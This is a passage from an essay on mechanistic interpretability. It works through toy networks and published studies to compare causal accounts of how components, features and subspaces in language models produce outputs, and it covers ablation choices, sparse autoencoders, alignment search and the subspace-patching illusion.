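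Lee and Bareinboim claim that theirs is the first definition within the standard framework to handle switches, preemption and overdetermination correctly. The definition has consequences for self-repair. If N computes q as −p, then p is a cause of the yes under Halpern's revision, because we can remove p while holding q at −2. Under the new definition p isn't a cause, because q changes with p, so the two always cancel. The new definition seems better for explaining why the model answered yes. But someone mapping how the model computes its score would still want to know that p adds 2 and q subtracts it.

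The verdicts also depend on which variables we include, as Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge. In the reserve variant, a is a cause if we include b as a variable, because we may then suppose that b is 0. If we instead treat b = 1 as a fixed background condition, r becomes 1 − a, and a looks like a switch between two routes to the same score. a is then no longer a cause, although the network hasn't changed. Scale is another obstacle, since Lee and Bareinboim tested their algorithm on random models with up to 20 variables, far fewer than even a pruned attribution graph usually contains.

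### The missing steps of a succession circuit

Methods for finding circuits often require every component to have a noticeable effect on the output. Because dependence isn't transitive, this rule can remove components that are essential to an earlier step. Mueller, citing Halpern, writes that dependence passes along a chain from A through B to C if B lies on every path from A to C and A can give B every value that B can take. He doubts that single neurons or heads often meet these conditions, since many other components influence B and the number of routes around it grows exponentially with the distance between layers.

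He suggests that chains would be transitive if B were the entire residual stream, through which all information passes. But a bottleneck alone doesn't guarantee transitivity. In N with a and b held at 1, we can treat p and q as a single node. All of u's influence passes through this node, and the answer depends on the node because p = 0 with q = −2 gives a no. But no value of u produces that combination, so the answer doesn't depend on u.

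Mueller illustrates the practical problem using Pythia 70M, a small model that predicts "4" after list items numbered 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues had published a circuit of features for this behaviour and found that it combined two mechanisms. One copies elements from earlier in the list, and the other promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism appeared at a feature in the attention part of layer 3 that had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show how the model computes that feature from the text.

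To find the missing steps, Mueller reran the same method with the activation of the layer 3 feature as the target, instead of the difference between two output logits. The new circuit contained features and edges that the original had left out. Some layer 0 features detect particular numbers. They feed into layer 1 features that detect sequences of numbers in any order, which feed into layer 2 features that detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with features for all commas and narrows to features for commas in lists of numbers. These inputs support the view that the layer 3 feature represents succession, but they also suggest that it responds mainly to numbers and less to other ordered lists.

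This is a single case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand, based on when they are active and which logits they affect. But it fits the difference-making account well. The number detectors made too little difference to the model's answer to appear in the circuit, but they do make a difference to the activity of the succession feature. However, a researcher has to know about the succession feature before choosing it as a target, and a map of influences is a natural place to find it.

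Keeping every local influence would make the circuit include too much. The new circuit also contained features that respond to numbers inside citations, probably because many of the example texts had citations. Mueller describes a trade-off between recall (the share of relevant components that a method finds) and the length of the explanation. He recommends using more varied texts, so that features tied to one kind of document drop out, and testing the circuit on texts that differ from these in controlled ways. How much to keep depends on the purpose. We need at least some of the steps that lead to a model's internal features to predict how it will behave on new inputs, but the components that directly affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning it.

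## Information spread across neurons and neurons shared between features

Each component of N carries a single quantity, so we could ask about them one at a time. With distributed encoding or superposition, a feature may not match any single neuron, so we have to choose a candidate cause before we can test it.

### A direction that no neuron matches

Take a network with two inputs, x and z, each 0 or 1, two neurons and one output:

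h1 = 0.8x + 0.6z, h2 = 0.6x − 0.8z, y = 0.8h1 + 0.6h2

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives y = (0.64 + 0.36)x + (0.48 − 0.48)z = x, so the input z changes both neurons but not the output.

The table shows what happens when we set one neuron to zero.

| Input | h1 | h2 | y | y without h1 | y without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, z = 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
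| x = 1, z = 1 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.12 | 1.12 |

Ablating h1 lowers y by 0.64 if z = 0 and by 1.12 if z = 1, even though z doesn't affect y in the intact network. The ablation removes h1's information about both x and z, so h2's dependence on z is no longer cancelled. Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever y exceeds 0.3. Removing h1 changes the answer when z = 1 but not when z = 0, so a researcher relying on this test might conclude that the network uses z.

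The signed and unsigned path sums also differ. Two paths lead from z to y, with products of 0.48 and −0.48, so the signed sum is 0 and the unsigned sum is 0.96. For x, both sums are 1. Ranking by unsigned sum therefore puts z almost level with x.

Now turn the axes by about 37 degrees and describe the same two activations by

v = 0.8h1 + 0.6h2 and w = −0.6h1 + 0.8h2.

These work out to v = x and w = −z, and the output is y = v. The network still computes the same function, but the routes from z now end at w, which has no arrow to y, so the unsigned sum for z falls from 0.96 to 0.

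N has the same weakness. Its two largest components, p = 2u and q = −2u, gave the input an unsigned influence of 4 at u = 1. If we describe them by p + q and p − q instead, this influence falls to 0, because p + q is 0 on both inputs and p − q does not affect the output.

On the all-paths account, an input's signed influence is therefore the same whichever axes we use inside the network, but its unsigned influence can change, and so can whether a path exists at all. A defender of the account could reply that neurons are the correct axes because the network computes each neuron separately. This is a good reply where a threshold acts on each neuron, because rotating the axes before the threshold would give a different network. In a purely linear stretch such as this one, the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer h1 and h2 to v and w.

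The difference-making account excludes z immediately, because y = x for every z. The account is harder to apply inside the network if neurons are the only variables we allow. Let the answer be yes when y exceeds 0.5, and let each neuron range over the values it takes on the four possible inputs. When x = 1 and z = 1, h1 = 1.4 alone guarantees a yes, since y is at least 1.12 − 0.48 = 0.64. When x = 1 and z = 0, we need both neurons to guarantee a yes. The explanation therefore changes with z, even though z is irrelevant to the answer. If we can replace the two conditions with a single weaker one, we get 0.8h1 + 0.6h2 > 0.5 in both cases, which is a condition on v alone. To find the right difference-maker, we have to include directions among the variables.

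### Three features in two neurons

Rotating the axes of two neurons gives only two new axes, so it cannot separate three features in superposition. In the smallest symmetrical example, the features have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If the features have strengths f1, f2 and f3, the activation is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

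A later component can read a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. For the first feature, this linear readout is

r1 = f1 − 0.5f2 − 0.5f3,

and the other two have the same form. Raising f1 by 1 raises r1 by 1 and lowers r2 and r3 by 0.5 each.

No intervention on the two neurons can avoid these side effects, because the three directions add up to zero and so r1 + r2 + r3 = 0 for every activation. Raising one readout therefore lowers at least one other. For example, if we raise r1 by 1 and hold r2 fixed, r3 falls by 1. If the output depends on all three readouts, no change to these neurons is an intervention on one readout in Woodward's sense, because it also affects the output through another.

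The interference can be hard to see in practice. Suppose the next layer sets negative readouts to zero and every active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Readouts | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the threshold removes the interference. With two, each comes through at half strength, and with three, nothing comes through. If each feature is independently active on 1 percent of inputs, only about 1 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. On most inputs, the network therefore behaves as though the features were separate.

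Switching on feature 1 has no effect on feature 2's readout when feature 2 is off, but halves it when feature 2 is on. A full list of causal influences should include this effect, because the slope of −0.5 is part of the computation. Researchers explaining answers on ordinary inputs may be able to leave it out, but only after checking how often the two features occur together.

### Causal abstraction

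If the candidate causes can be directions as well as neurons, we need a test for whether a proposed feature plays the role we assign to it. Causal abstraction provides one by comparing the network with a simpler causal model. In Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the comparison uses two maps. The alignment map τ translates the network's activations into values of the simpler model's variables, and a second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. The simpler model H is an exact abstraction of the network L if

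τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i, where Run gives the values that result. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and intervene on the simpler model.

In the most straightforward kind of abstraction, each variable of the simpler model has its own group of neurons. For example, if one neuron computes max(0, x1 − x2) and another computes max(0, x2 − x1), their values are equal only when x1 = x2. The pair can therefore represent the variable "x1 equals x2", which neither neuron can represent alone.

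Exact abstraction is rare in trained networks, so researchers use a graded measure, interchange intervention accuracy. They run both the network and the simpler model on a base input, but set a variable in the simpler model, and the network components aligned with it, to the values they take on a source input. The accuracy is the share of trials in which the two outputs agree.

We can calculate it for N. Suppose the simpler model has one variable, S, which copies the input u, and answers yes when S = 1. If we align S with a, the outputs agree for three of the four pairs of base and source inputs. They disagree when we patch a = 0 into the run with u = 1, because b keeps the answer at yes. If we align S with a and b together, the outputs agree for all four pairs, so grouping solves the redundancy problem. But aligning S with p alone also gives perfect agreement. Perfect agreement therefore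 doesn't show that we have found the only place where the network represents a variable. If we compare exact scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the alignment with p fails, because patching p gives scores of −1 and 2 where the simpler model predicts 0 and 1.

Selecting groups of neurons cannot separate the two inputs in the rotated network, because both neurons carry both inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal Abstraction* that an ordinary intervention, by definition, replaces everything that determines a neuron's value, so it cannot isolate a quantity that shares its neurons with another. They extend the theory of causal abstraction to interventions that change part of what determines an activation and keep the rest.

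Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, uses interventions of this kind:

1. Turn the axes of a layer's activation space, for both the base run and the source run.
2. Replace one or more of the new coordinates in the base run with their values from the source run.
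3. Turn the axes back and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with what the simpler model predicts, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.
5. Repeat until the rotation stops improving.

Only the rotation changes during the search. The network and the simpler model stay as they were.

In the rotated network, let the base input be x = 1, z = 0 and the source input x = 0, z = 1. A simpler model in which the output copies x predicts that patching x will give y = 0. Patching h1 gives y = 0.84, while patching v gives exactly 0.

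### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a task from psychology. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is "true" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. They trained a small three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly. They then asked whether the network first compares w with x and y with z, then combines the two results, as we might expect a person to.

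To test this, they aligned the two intermediate results with parts of the first layer. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, a learned rotation reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00. The best grouping of neurons found by direct search reached 0.60, and the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Guessing would give about 0.50. A researcher who tested only groups of neurons would probably have concluded that the network doesn't compute the two comparisons.

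The figures come from the examples used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. The direct search also covered only groups of adjacent neurons, so it doesn't rule out other groupings. Still, the gap between 0.60 and 1.00 is large. In the second layer, the best rotation for 16 neurons reached only 0.57, so a rotation could isolate the two comparisons only early in the network.

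The network might instead store the objects' identities and compare them at the last moment. The researchers looked for the first object's identity in the layer and in the part of it that represented the first comparison. Accuracy was near 0.50 in both cases, which supports the view that the network represents the comparison itself.

A similar check had a different result in BERT, a Google language model that the team had further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using a rotation, the team found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, with an accuracy of 1.00. But with a second rotation, they could divide this subspace into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore represented the two words rather than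 the relation between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. The BERT result shows why this distinction matters, because the subspace was relevant to the answer but the first test had misidentified its role.

The search can also succeed on a network that hasn't been trained. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks, which answered at chance. They could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but they could in networks with far more neurons than input dimensions, because a large random layer has many directions to choose from. A high accuracy is therefore more convincing when the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size. Spurious success is already a concern with rotations, and it becomes much more serious if the alignment map can take any form.

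Even with a correct alignment, we still have to choose which other variables to hold fixed. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the same kind of task. One variable, B1, records whether the first pair matches, another, B2, records whether the second does, and the output depends on whether B1 and B2 are equal. We can also describe the same system by B1 and a variable D that already holds the final answer, which the output copies. Each description can be converted into the other without losing information. Changing B1 reverses the output if we hold B2 fixed, but does nothing if we hold D fixed. B1 therefore causes the output in only the first description, even though it has the same value in both on every input. To determine whether a feature causes the output, we also have to specify which variables make up the rest of the network's state.

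### Features from sparse autoencoders

Alignment search requires a hypothesis about which variables the network uses. To look for features without one, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The items on the list are called latents. An encoder computes how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder adds up their directions:

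f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here, h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, f contains the strengths, and σ sets most of them to zero. The W's and b's are parameters that training adjusts to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active latents. The transcoders used to build attribution graphs are a variant of this design.

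The penalty selects one decomposition when several fit the activations. With three features in two neurons, the activation (1, 0) could come from feature 1 alone at strength 1, or from feature 1 at strength 2 plus the other two at strength 1. The penalty favours the first, which is correct if features are rarely active together.

The penalty can also favour a wrong list of features. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). If the autoencoder has room for a fourth latent pointing in that direction, it can represent this activation with one active latent instead of two. The penalty is then lower when the autoencoder treats a frequent combination as a separate feature.

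In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the latents are canonical, meaning unique, complete and indivisible. They compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and inserted latents from larger ones into smaller ones. Some inserted latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder's set of latents was incomplete. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the smallest autoencoder.

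To test whether latents can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, which had 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues claim that making autoencoders larger is unlikely to find canonical units, but not that such units are impossible.

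The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the random starting point of its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting points. In autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30 percent of the features appeared across different starting points.

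A larger comparison makes the 30 percent figure look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on a layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so the gap between 30 and 75 percent doesn't measure progress.

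The unstable features mattered much less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and this still harmed the model's predictions less. The unstable features also lay in a region of activation space that was similar from run to run, even though their individual directions differed. We would expect this if the autoencoders had learned the same subspace but represented it with different axes. In that case, a researcher could reasonably name the subspace as the candidate cause but would have little reason to prefer any one direction in it.

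Stable features can still be the wrong ones, because every run may make the same mistake. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while explaining about 71 percent of the variation. On real activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random values. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones, both for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The editing result is more troubling here, because it makes a successful edit weak evidence that a feature is a unit of the network's own computation.

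*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests more directly whether features can stand for the variables of a simpler causal model. One task consists of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. The simpler model first computes the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. A good set of features should let a researcher change the position without changing the letter. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for the position variable in Llama 3.1 8B.

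| What the researchers patched | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 77% | 91% |
| Selected neurons | 66% | 73% |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 58% | 65% |
| The layer's whole activation | 46% | 68% |

The autoencoder latents did worse than plain neurons here, but the two performed about equally well on another task, which required separating a city's country, continent and language. Alignment search did best overall, but it had an advantage because it could build its directions to suit the variable, while the other methods could only select from a fixed list. The comparison between neurons and latents is fair because the researchers selected both by the same procedure, though it applies only to the publicly available autoencoders they tested.

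No method did well on addition. The simpler model included a variable for carrying a one, and the results were no better than chance in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with only faint signs of success in Llama. These models may add without carrying, as Haiku seems to, or the carry may exist but not lie along any straight direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on the benchmark, states that methods with non-linear maps improved substantially on the earlier results. If the carry exists in a non-linear form, a feature may have to be more general than a direction or subspace, although more flexible maps also make it easier to find an alignment by chance.

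These results are evidence against treating a list of latents as the network's own list of causes, but weaker evidence against using latents to form hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues note in their theoretical paper that autoencoders never reconstruct activations perfectly, so a causal model built on latents is at best an approximation of the network. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), a small-scale study, found that interventions on meaningful-looking features often lacked the intended effects, but that changing the training objective to take causal effects into account produced features with predictable effects.

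### A subspace shared by many processes

Researchers can also search for a subspace by its effects instead of by how well it reconstructs activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) proposes that language models have a limited set of representations that many processes share. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing remains automatic. The team finds these representations, called the J-space, by measuring the average causal effect of activations on later outputs across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped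 develop the theory, locate the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

This way of selecting representations resembles the all-paths account because it starts with influence on the output and doesn't require a simpler model. An average over many contexts indicates what a direction tends to do, but not whether it affected the answer to a particular prompt. Researchers also may not be able to change each concept in a shared subspace separately. For example, the three features in two neurons share a subspace and all affect later components, but no intervention changes only one of their readouts. Evidence for a J-space therefore supports the claim that a subspace can be a cause, but doesn't establish how to divide it.

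### Does the feature or do its neurons cause the output?

One might doubt that even a well-chosen feature causes anything. In the rotated network, h1 and h2 determine the value of v, and the network computes y from h1 and h2, so v seems to have no further effect on y.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this argument about minds and brains. Applied to the network, his exclusion argument has four premises:

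1. The feature depends on the neurons, so v cannot change unless h1 or h2 changes.
2. The neurons' activations are sufficient for the output.
3. An effect does not have two distinct sufficient causes, except in cases of overdetermination.
4. The feature is distinct from the neurons' exact state, because many states have the same v.

Since this doesn't look like overdetermination, the neurons exclude the feature as a cause. Kim thought mental properties must either reduce to physical ones or have no effects of their own. The second premise is controversial for brains but true by construction for networks.

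The third premise is easier to question. With two rocks, or with a and b in N, we can remove one sufficient cause and keep the other. But we cannot remove v without changing h1 or h2, so v and the neurons are not independent causes. This makes it less puzzling that both are sufficient for the output, but it doesn't determine which we should cite.

Stephen Yablo answered in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring it about and nothing unnecessary. He imagines a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, who pecks when she sees a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at any other shade of red, so the triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause.

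In the rotated network with x = 1 and z = 1, the neurons' exact state is (1.4, −0.2) and the output is 1. The state (0.8, 0.6) would have given the same output, so the exact state is too specific, like scarlet. The feature value v = 1 is enough for this output and necessary for it, so proportionality favours the feature over its neurons. But if we want to explain a yes with a threshold of 0.5, v = 1 is also too specific. The proportional cause is then that v exceeds 0.5, which is the condition we reached by loosening the neurons' values with Strevens's procedure.

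However, proportionality is too strict a requirement on causes, because almost nothing we ordinarily call a cause would meet it. The triangle's being scarlet would not count as a cause of the pecking, nor v = 1 as a cause of the yes. Even redness may not count. If the pigeon would also have pecked when someone tickled her chin, then redness was not necessary, and the proportional cause becomes "it was red or someone tickled her". Ruling out such combinations requires something like Strevens's cohesion, which has its own difficulties in networks.

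Proportionality also depends on which alternatives we consider. If the pigeon only sees scarlet and blue triangles, then scarlet is as proportional as red. If z is always 1, the rotated network has only two states, (1.4, −0.2) and (0.6, −0.8), and the neurons' exact state tracks the output just as well as v does. The feature is the better candidate only when z can vary. The range of inputs is part of the explanatory framework, so we can't use proportionality to choose between the feature and the neurons' exact state without specifying a framework.

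It seems best to use proportionality to choose which cause to cite, without denying that the others are causes. We can then cite the neurons to explain how the network produced the output, and the feature to explain why the output was 1 rather than 0. Kim's argument gives us no reason to remove either, unless we insist that only one level of description can contain causes.

Superposition complicates this verdict because "feature" can then mean either the feature's strength, f1, or its readout, r1. With three features in two neurons, the activation is (0, 0) both when all three strengths are 0 and when all three are 1. The strength f1 therefore doesn't depend on these neurons alone, and Kim's first premise is false of it. If an earlier layer computes f1, then f1 is an earlier cause whose effects pass through the neurons, so it doesn't compete with them. The readout r1 does depend on the neurons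 alone, so the exclusion argument applies to it. When all three features are active, f1 is 1 and r1 is 0, so the claim that "the feature" caused the answer may be true of only one of them.

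## Interventions that open routes the network does not normally use

When we set p to zero on input 1, N gives a score of −1. N never produces this score without intervention, because p and q are either both 0 or else 2 and −2, so they always cancel. The test shows that p could decide the answer if it changed while q stayed the same, but not that p decided anything in the undisturbed run. Both accounts use such tests, so both have to deal with states that occur only when a researcher intervenes.

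### Two neurons on a circle

Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle of radius 1, so that h1 = cos θ and h2 = sin θ, where the angle θ depends on the input. If all angles are equally common, each neuron has a mean activation of 0. Mean ablation of both neurons then sets the pair to (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which no input produces.

Whether this matters depends on the later layers. Suppose a later neuron computes k = max(0, 1 − |h1| − |h2|). Everywhere on the circle, |h1| + |h2| is at least 1, so k is 0 on every input. At the centre, where mean ablation puts (h1, h2), k is 1. Mean ablation therefore removes the information about the angle and also switches on a neuron that is otherwise always off. If the output changes, either could be the reason.

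Zero ablation has the same effect as mean ablation here because the mean is zero. Resampling both neurons from one other input avoids the problem, since the new pair also lies on the circle, but resampling only one neuron does not. For example, if the pair is (1, 0) and we take h1 from an input where the pair is (0, 1), we get (0, 0) again. If we take h2 instead, we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

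In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that patching single coordinates between enough pairs of inputs eventually produces activations outside the natural set, unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also examined three common methods in trained models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than samples of natural activations differed from each other.

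### What zero, mean and resampled ablation ask

The choice of replacement value can reverse a result even in N. Suppose that inputs 0 and 1 are equally common, so a and b each have a mean of 0.5, and that we ablate a and b together.

| Ablation | Values given to a and b | Answer on input 1 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 0 | no | What happens if these components add nothing? |
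| Mean | 0.5 and 0.5 | yes | What happens if they send their average value on every input? |
| Resampled | both 0 or both 1, equally often | no half the time | What happens if they carry information about a randomly chosen input? |

With zero ablation, N outputs no on both inputs. With mean ablation, it outputs yes on both, because 0.5 + 0.5 is enough to fill the capped sum. Both methods remove all the information that a and b carry, and both leave N right on one of the two inputs. But a researcher who looked only at input 1 would conclude from zero ablation that the pair is necessary, and from mean ablation that it is irrelevant. Mueller and colleagues make this dependence on the replacement value explicit by including the value in their definition of an indirect effect.

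*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the network needs. Spoofing inserts false information, so later components treat the input as a different one or as unlike any input from training. Setting a and b to zero on input 1 both deletes and spoofs, since they send zero on input 0.

To reduce spoofing, the paper replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average. This answers a fourth question, which is how well the network could do without the component's information. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, for the median component of GPT-2 small, this method did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation, and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. By this measure, most of the damage in the other tests came from the replacement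 values. However, the method might understate a component's importance if the best constant opens a helpful route that is normally closed.

### Faithfulness scores

The same problem affects tests of whole circuits. Researchers call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the full network's performance. They often measure this by ablating everything outside the circuit and calculating what percentage of the logit difference remains. For N on input 1, we can use the score y instead. If a proposed circuit consists only of p and q, ablating a and b to zero lowers y from 1 to 0, so the circuit is 0 percent faithful, but ablating them to their means leaves y at 1, so the circuit is 100 percent faithful.

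Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, showed that this is a practical problem. They list six choices behind every such test:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- which text positions to ablate;
- whether to use noising or denoising;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

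They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices. They then retested published circuits for three tasks: the John and Mary sentences, completing code documentation, and recalling which sport an athlete plays. The scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes. For the John and Mary circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

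Mean and resampled ablation, like patching between two similar prompts, preserve whatever the chosen texts share. A circuit can therefore pass a mean-ablation test while relying on components outside it that zero ablation would remove. Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that ablating a circuit supports a claim about that ablation on the prompts tested, but doesn't establish that the behaviour has a unique location.

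### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching a direction can go wrong in a less obvious way, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. Consider a layer with two neurons, h1 = u and h2 = 0. The input u also bypasses the layer through the residual stream, and the output is

y = u + 2h2.

Since h2 is always 0, y always equals u. The neuron h1 varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning no change to it can affect the output. The neuron h2 is dormant, which means it could affect the output but never varies.

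Now we patch along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71), from a run with u = 1 into a run with u = 0.

1. The pair of activations is (1, 0) in the first run and (0, 0) in the second.
2. We measure how far each pair extends along v, which gives 0.71 and 0. The difference of 0.71 comes entirely from h1.
3. We add this difference, in the direction v, to the second run. The pair becomes 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5).
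4. The output becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, exactly as if the input had been 1.

Patching along v changes y because it uses the disconnected neuron's difference between the inputs to change the dormant neuron, which affects the output. Patching h1 alone, h2 alone or both together would have left y at 0. The direction v therefore appears to carry the input to the output, even though replacing the whole layer has no effect.

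Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the John and Mary sentences, the model's answer depends on which name comes first. They used alignment search to look for a direction that encodes this order in the layer 8 MLP, where earlier work had found no significant contribution. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. For comparison, they searched the residual stream too. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

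| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on the disconnected part of the direction, while the effect in the residual stream hardly depended on it. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it unlikely that the search had found something the MLP had learned.

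### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed alignment search, say they think these cases are discoveries about distributed representations rather than illusions. Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part.

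Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. Its three neurons are (x, 0, x) and its output is y = 2h2 + h3, so h3 corresponds to the bypass in our example. Everyone agrees that h3 carries the signal. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), preserves only 20 percent of the effect. The test for illusions therefore rejects (0, 0, 1), even though it is the one direction that is clearly faithful.

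This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we stretch it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, it keeps the whole effect. For example, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the neurons from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and y = 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. Their broader point still holds. The illusory direction in this network, (0.71, 0.71, 0), has a remainder along the same line, so it also passes the rescaled test, which therefore can't distinguish it from the faithful direction.

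In our two-neuron layer, the remainder of v points along h2, which doesn't vary, so patching along it does nothing. The real signal bypasses this layer, unlike in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. They accept that their labels for the directions in that network are artificial, because rotating the axes can exchange the directions' roles. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that goes around them, so their evidence from GPT-2 is stronger than their toy example.

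Wu and colleagues also object that the patch in the MLP made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the direction in the residual stream. They conclude that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a task, and that three components with effects this large would reliably change the answer. The two sides measure different behaviours. The MLP patch substantially changes the score but rarely changes which name the model chooses, so it would mainly mislead someone who measures influence on the score.

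A second experiment, on factual recall, is less convincing. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to return the answer from the other prompt and would probably not work for other facts.

The two sides largely agree that the patch changed the output through a route that is nearly inactive in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues are right that this is a real discovery about what the MLP could do, but it is poor evidence that the model uses this MLP to track the order of names. Their remaining safeguard is to trust an alignment only when its accuracy is high, and more recent work has tested whether that is enough.

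### Activations outside the usual range

An activation that leaves its usual range doesn't always invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computations, as would be the case if we set h1 to 7 in the two-neuron layer. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. The right label depends on the claim, because a researcher who only wants to know what the layer can do has no reason to exclude hidden pathways.

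One example is a small circuit that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B makes the circuit classify both as A. For one input, the change happens through a unit that inputs from class A normally use, but for the other it relies entirely on a unit that is silent on every natural input. The success rate alone can't distinguish these two cases.

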